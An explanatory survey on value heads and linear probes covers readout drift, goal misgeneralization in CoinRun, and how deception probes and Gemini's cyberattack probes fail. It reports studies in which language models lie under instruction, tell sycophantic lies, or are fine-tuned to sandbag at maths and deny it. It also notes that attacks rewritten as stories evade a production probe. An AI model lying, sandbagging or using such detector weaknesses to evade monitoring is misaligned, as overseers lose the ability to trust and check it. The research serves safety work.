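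The value head caused trouble when Nijjer used it to judge imagined sequences, which is also how a planner would use a critic head. One scoring rule kept adding the head's forecasts after the imagined agent had died, although the network had never trained on what comes after death. Between 10% and 38% of the sequences this rule selected for the agent to imitate ended in lava. A replacement rule avoided this but also reduced the credit for success, because reaching the goal ends the sequence too. Sequences that wandered without reaching the goal kept the head's high forecasts, so they nearly always outranked successful ones (an AUC of 0.004). Nijjer fixed both problems by ranking sequences with enough predicted reward above all those that relied on the head's forecasts.

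The part of the agent that chooses actions had also kept learning but still lost the skill, so continued learning alone doesn't guarantee that a skill will last. Nijjer froze the world model and tried to restore the skill using only imagined experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in all three runs, while imitating the best imagined sequences succeeded in all three. Nijjer doesn't know why, but suspects the value head's optimism or the noisier updates of reinforcement learning. The result fits Byrnes's preference for supervised heads. These results come from three runs per experiment in small grid worlds, with a reward head that could practise on every old task.

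### Corrections that change other forecasts

Each correction can disturb forecasts for situations that it has nothing to do with, as when the robot's burn raised its forecast for a cold pan. For a linear head, correcting situation A changes the forecast for situation B by

change = learning rate × error × (f_A · f_B)

where f_A and f_B are the features of the two situations. The hot and cold pans shared two active features, so the forecast for the cold pan rose by 0.25 × 0.80 × 2 = 0.40. If the head's errors also change the network, there is a second term, which depends on how far an adjustment to A's features also moves B's.

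Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, study this side effect, called churn, which is a change in a network's output for situations outside the latest batch of training data. They cite a 2022 finding by Tom Schaul and colleagues that one ordinary update changed an agent's preferred action in about 10% of its stored situations. These changes don't have to reflect large changes in value, since a tiny one can reverse a preference between two nearly equal actions. The more serious problem is that churn can build on itself, because changed values lead to different actions, and both affect the targets for the next update.

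The remedy that Tang and Berseth propose takes a second batch of situations at each step and penalizes the network if its outputs for them differ from those of its previous version. For the value network, the penalty is the average of

(new forecast − previous forecast)²

With this penalty, a standard agent that chooses actions by their estimated value had less churn and scored higher in a set of simple video games. In agents that learn values and actions in separate networks, reducing churn in the values helped only slightly, while reducing it in the actions often helped more. Tang and Berseth suspect that these agents' slowly updated copies of the value network already limit churn in the values.

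A critic head could use the same penalty, which resembles holding w·f constant for familiar situations. But the penalty compares the network only with a very recent version of itself, so slow drift can still add up over thousands of updates. It also preserves wrong forecasts as well as right ones. If the pain head already predicted 0.87 for the timer's beep, the penalty would work against the correction that should lower it.

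Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. For example, many units may stop responding to any input. *Forager* (2026) tests agents in a small simulated world where the task keeps switching. Agents trained with DQN, which learns the value of each action, showed no severe loss. Agents trained with PPO, which adjusts its choice of actions more directly, lost plasticity, but a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values prevented the loss completely. Shrinking the weights, with or without adding random noise, also helped.

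A linear read-only head can learn as long as the features it reads respond differently to different situations, so the main danger is that the world model stops forming new features. A pain head in an unfamiliar garage might then receive every correction and still be unable to tell a live cable from a dead one. Some remedies could create a different problem, since pulling the world model's weights back towards their starting values may change the features the head reads.

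### Training the network to stay readable

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) compares frozen readers with heads that train alongside a language model. In small networks trained on artificial stories, where every fact was known exactly, frozen readers fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Dingeto then used about 7,000 pairs of activity patterns, without labels, to fit a map that restored the readers in all nine cases. In six of these, Dingeto had moved the reader to a network that started from different random weights.

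This agrees with Duan's results on larger models. In the three cases that Dingeto examined closely, a pure rotation recovered only about half of the loss. Recovering nearly all of it also required stretching or mixing the features along 16 to 64 of the 256 directions. Real drift was therefore more complicated than the robot's 60-degree rotation, but a linear map could still largely undo it.

Dingeto's alternative adds linear heads during training and lets their errors change the network, which then minimizes

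total loss = language-modelling loss + w × head loss

where w sets how much the heads count. In the artificial stories, new probes could afterwards read all of the chosen facts at almost no cost. Dingeto repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, with heads that detected which of a set of common words had appeared in the recent text. The cost is the increase in language-modelling loss, measured in nats. An increase of 0.010 nats lowers the probability that the model gives to the correct next token by about 1% on average.

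| Words tracked | Weight on head loss | Cost (nats) | AUC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64, balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512, balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

The harm to the model was 0.010, too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words it was much larger, although part of the increase may come from the larger weight on the head loss. The model has only 768 features at the layer the heads read, so 30,000 heads that shaped the features in this way could do a lot of harm. Read-only heads would avoid the harm but also lose the protection.

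Every AUC in the table comes from a new probe that Dingeto trained afterward, not from the heads. A head and a network that learn together can adapt to each other, so a low error for the head doesn't prove that a separately trained probe could recover the information. This check proved necessary in a first attempt with 512 words, where the heads reached a low training error but new probes recovered nothing extra from the features. Most of the words were absent from most passages, so the heads scored well by always predicting "absent".

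A pain head could fail in the same way. If the robot hurts itself in one hour out of 720 and receives a zero for all the others, a head that always forecasts no pain is right 99.86% of the time. Dingeto balanced the loss by giving the rare cases up to 100 times more weight. This penalizes a head more for missing the rare cases, but it also inflates the forecasts. With a weight of 100 on painful hours, a head with no information about the situation would forecast a 12% chance of pain every hour instead of 0.14%. People could still use the forecasts to compare plans, but they would have to rescale them before reading them as probabilities.

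The protection lasts only as long as the heads keep training. When Dingeto removed them and kept training the language model, the average AUC of newly fitted probes fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 within 250 steps, and to 0.80 after 2,000. A model that had never had the heads scored 0.78. Since Dingeto fitted new probes each time, readout drift can't explain the loss. The information had become largely unreadable to any linear head, even when the new training text was the same kind as the old. Applying the head loss at only every tenth step kept the AUC at about 0.87, and worked even better for a related task, identifying the word eight positions back.

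Byrnes would want the heads to be read-only. Dingeto's aren't, but they reward accurate forecasts rather than low ones, so they don't teach the network to hide anything. The method made only the chosen words easier to read, and most of the results on Pythia come from single runs. Making a fact readable also doesn't mean the model uses it. When Dingeto altered the activity that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour hardly changed. A harm head could likewise read a feature that plays no part in how the system chooses its plans.

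### More corrections of the same kind

Continued correction can keep a head accurate about its signal in the kinds of situations where the corrections occur. It counters readout drift and, if the head's errors reach the network, erasure too. But neither correction nor replay can separate the signal from a perfect correlate. If a dead sensor recorded no pain while the robot's hand burned, every replay would train the head again to predict no pain from such a burn.

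Low error is an equally poor guide to which source of information the features rely on. Vakalis gave a model two ways to learn the same quantity, from single images or from a pattern over time, either of which was enough alone. Vakalis then reversed which loss would do more harm, expecting the model to switch sources, but it relied on the images in both cases. Near the point where the pattern over time became usable, repeated runs with the same design and data gave different results. Engineers who want to know what a head depends on would therefore have to test each trained system, even if they had already tested another with the same design and data.

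Nijjer's reward head separated success from failure almost perfectly across four grid-world tasks, in which the agent is rewarded for reaching a green goal square. A head that responded to the agent standing on a green square would have done just as well on every task and after every change in the features. Distinguishing a reward predictor from a green-square detector would require a green square that gives no reward, which further training on the same four tasks would not provide.

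## What trained heads respond to in unfamiliar situations

An unrewarded green square would test Nijjer's reward head without further training. Unlike tests of drift, such tests keep the network fixed and change only the situation, so drift in the network's features can't cause an error.

### A coin at the end of the level

In the simple video game CoinRun, an agent runs from left to right past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was the only source of reward and was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

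Langosco and colleagues also tested the agents' value head separately from their behaviour, comparing its average output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The head had learned to predict reward at the end of the level, where it had always come in training.

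The agent's behaviour also didn't match its value head. In levels where the agent could pass through the end wall, the head gave its highest value to standing just in front of the wall, which would suggest that the agent stops there. But the agent ran through and kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. In this type of agent, the value head helps train the part that chooses actions but isn't used when the agent acts. Byrnes's heads influence each decision, so the mismatch should be smaller in his design.

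Later work on CoinRun mostly measures behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere. Langosco's agents needed more variety in a maze game, where they kept heading for the usual corner until the goal could appear across quite a large region. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can pursue a correlate of the goal and still count as nearly optimal in training if the levels that distinguish the two are rare enough. These behavioural results don't show whether the agents' value heads improved too.

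In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. Methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask did so only after the agent had made mistakes. Byrnes's warning signs for a concept that has reached its limit would have to appear before such mistakes.

### Four kinds of test case

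The CoinRun test worked because it varied the coin and the position separately. An ordinary test set may contain very few cases where a signal and its correlate come apart. Suppose the robot's pain head responds only to "stove on", and engineers test it on 1,000 pans (the numbers are invented):

| | Stove on | Stove off |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | 480 cases, all correct | 10 cases, all wrong |
| No pain | 10 cases, all wrong | 500 cases, all correct |

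The head is right 98% of the time and has an AUC of 0.98, although it doesn't respond to the heat of the handle. With 250 pans in each cell, its accuracy would be 50% and its AUC 0.5. With only the two kinds of pan it gets wrong, both scores would be 0. An AUC far below 0.5 therefore suggests that the head is responding to something negatively correlated with the signal in that test.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models as they answered factual questions. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, told the models either to be honest or to give false answers. In 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model may have given the correct answer anyway. On the largest model, the probe separated honest answers from successful lies with an AUC of 1.000, and from correct answers given under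 instructions to lie with an AUC of 0.998.

The probe had therefore learned to detect the instruction, or perhaps an intention to deceive, rather than whether the answer was false. This didn't show in the overall score because the labels also came from the instruction. Kumar points out that such a probe could still help detect when a model is operating under deceptive instructions. The Neurologic Pain Signature had a similar weakness, which researchers found only when they tested painless sensations, such as finger tapping.

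### Negated sentences and harder questions

Adding the word "not" to a statement can make it unfamiliar enough to mislead a probe trained on a language model. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on LLaMA 30B using true and false statements about six topics, including animals, cities and inventions. On a seventh topic, scientific facts, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37% to 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to 53% to 60%.

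A probe that responded to familiar pairings, such as the earth and orbiting the sun, would fail in this way, because a statement of a familiar pairing is usually true without a "not" and false with one. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlated with truth in the training data but not in general.

How a probe responds to unfamiliar statements depends partly on which layer it reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on 1,116 statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same form but had an AUC close to 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way handled both. The early layers mostly represented truth in a form that reverses when a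 sentence is negated, so there was little else for these probes to learn from. A pain head would be similarly limited if its world model had no feature for a hot handle.

Even in later layers, probes did poorly on questions harder than those they were trained on. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the best direction for detecting truth also changed, becoming almost perpendicular to the one without the question. These experiments used small models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

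*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that probes for correct answers generally failed on new tasks, and that probes trained on different tasks mostly pointed in quite different directions. The model could still have a general representation of truth, however. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

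A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. The features therefore contained a direction that also worked for sycophantic lies, but training on narrower data hadn't found it.

### Lies told in character

When a model is instructed to lie, a false answer is also what the prompt asks for and what the model is most likely to write. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separated these correlates of lying by testing probes on 8,916 responses from three language models. Each model answered questions once as a normal assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

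In the easier test, each answer appeared after the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the character. In the harder test, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also ran a compliance test in which only the wrong answer followed an instruction. For example, the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives the AUC for selected probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

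| Training data | Each answer with its own prompt | Both with the character's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements, some negated | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
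| Similar statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last row is a new probe, which von Klinski and colleagues trained on data in which obedience was no longer a sign of honesty. Some of the training prompts ordered the model to give the wrong answer. The researchers then supplied both the right and the wrong answer and labelled each by whether it was true.

The perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising after that training. The result with the character's prompt is better evidence, because the probe wasn't trained on these characters. But removing the known correlates may still leave others. On the newer Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on compliance and on two similar tests, but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The probe must have relied on something that none of the three tests had isolated.

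Researchers also disagree about what a lie detector should detect. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the normal assistant believes, even when the model is playing a part. Ying and colleagues built a test in which the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and they count true statements in that test as lies because such statements break the user's expectation. No probe could satisfy both definitions on the same text. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, adds that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. Even a perfect falsehood detector would miss these statements, so better training on true and false sentences wouldn't close this gap between what the probe detects and what it is meant to detect.

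### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct way to find out what a head responds to is to compare two cases that differ in only one factor, known as a counterfactual pair. *PRTS* (2026) does this for a value estimate in a robot model, scoring one recording of the robot grasping shoes under both the correct instruction and a wrong one. The value stayed between 0.04 and 0.20 under the wrong instruction and was consistently higher under the correct one. Since the actions were identical, the estimate must depend on the instruction and not only on how skilfully the robot moves. However, an estimate based only on whether the robot was near the named object could also pass this test.

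The same sentence can be a lie or an honest answer, depending on what the model knows. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, which is a lie if earlier tests have shown that it does. For Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies in the dataset were denials of this kind, so checking only whether a reply denied knowledge detected lies with an AUC of 0.916, without using the model's activity.

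Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. On these replies, detectors built by comparing Llama's activity in deceptive and honest roles no longer did better than random directions, so they had mainly been responding to the wording.

Al Zami and colleagues built a different detector that did better. They used questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, and followed each with the same scripted denial. The detector separated lies from honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. The lies and honest denials still answered different questions, so knowledge was not the only difference between them.

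Changing only one factor is hard in text. This is a problem for reward models, which predict how people would rate a language model's reply and so resemble a critic head whose signal is human approval. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on pairs of answers that differ mainly in one quality that should affect the rating. But rewriting an answer to change that quality can also change its length or layout, so the method adds pairs labelled as ties, in which neither answer is relevant to the question. If the model has learned to reward bullet points, these ties teach it that bullet points don't improve an irrelevant answer.

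Researchers can intervene on the features instead of changing the text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) finds neurons whose activity is tied to irrelevant properties such as length, and alters them while the model scores a reply. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the features that should affect the reward from those that shouldn't, which makes the predicted reward much less sensitive to length and flattery. For a linear critic head, the effect of an intervention is easy to calculate from the weights, but it is difficult to know what the feature represents. A neuron tied to length, for example, may also carry information about quality.

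Interventions can also show whether the rest of the network uses what a probe detects. Ying and colleagues found that pushing the model's activity along directions specific to one kind of truth raised its confidence in correct answers, while pushing along the direction that detected every kind slightly reduced it. The most general detector was therefore less closely connected to the model's answers than the specific ones.

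### Long prompts in production

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to test probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The training data contained short attacks, conversations that gradually became malicious, ordinary requests, and harmless security questions that resembled attacks. One of the tests that differed from the training data placed an attack inside a very long prompt full of computer code.

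| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within a sliding window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, scored by its highest tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

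The linear probe probably failed because it averages its scores across all tokens, not because it tracked the wrong property. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a request of 100 tokens barely changes that average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but without training on long prompts it still missed most attacks placed among the code. Using only the highest scores caught every attack in a long prompt, but a single misleading passage could then cause a false alarm. A critic head that scored a long plan would have the same tradeoff between missing one dangerous step and flagging almost everything.

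Kramár and colleagues chose the sliding-window probe for further experiments. It takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, and it handled long prompts without having trained on them. Including long prompts in the training also worked, but required 22 times the resources. But when another model rewrote attacks as stories, the sliding-window probe missed 42.5% of them, not much better than the linear probe's 47.6%.

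### Whether larger models make detectors more faithful

A more capable model might represent truth or danger more clearly, which would make the right feature easier for a head to find. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Prompts gave the models various reasons to lie about trivia questions whose answers they knew. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise argues that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, although it counts any AUC above 0.5 as success.

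Other shifts produced the opposite result. Kumar asked Gemma models to answer in eight styles, including pirate, poet and robot. Probes trained on plain answers had an average AUC of 0.65 on the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.76 on the 4-billion, 0.61 on the 12-billion and 0.49 on the 27-billion. Kumar suggests that the larger models followed the style instructions more faithfully, which removed the superficial cues the probes had relied on.

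Adding four of the styles to the training data gave an AUC of 0.98 on the other four, even on the largest model. Kumar concludes that the decline with size comes entirely from narrow training data. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because the probe on the largest model also moved from layer 27 to layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained only on plain answers already scored 0.92 on the same four styles, so most of the improvement came from the change of layer.

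Further training of the model can also make a detector less general. Ying and colleagues compared Llama models that had only been pretrained with versions trained further as assistants. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 8 and 70 billion parameter pretrained models, but 0.59 and 0.62, respectively, in the assistant versions.

The detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested also did much worse when training, rather than a prompt, had taught the model to lie. They fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly at maths, and to deny it. Because a model trained to say something false may come to believe it, they kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the statement was false. A probe trained on honest and dishonest statements of fact had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy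 on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on trained ones. The balanced accuracy of a probe that read the model's reply to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The AUC of both probes fell only to 0.75, so part of the problem was that the cut-off no longer suited the new cases.

Readout drift can't explain these losses, because Cooney and colleagues trained new probes for every fine-tuned model. To look for the cause, they prompted the original models to conceal what they knew about a user's gender, a behaviour they had also trained through fine-tuning. The probe trained on statements of fact was close to chance here too, so it had trouble with this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning had made the lies harder for it to detect.
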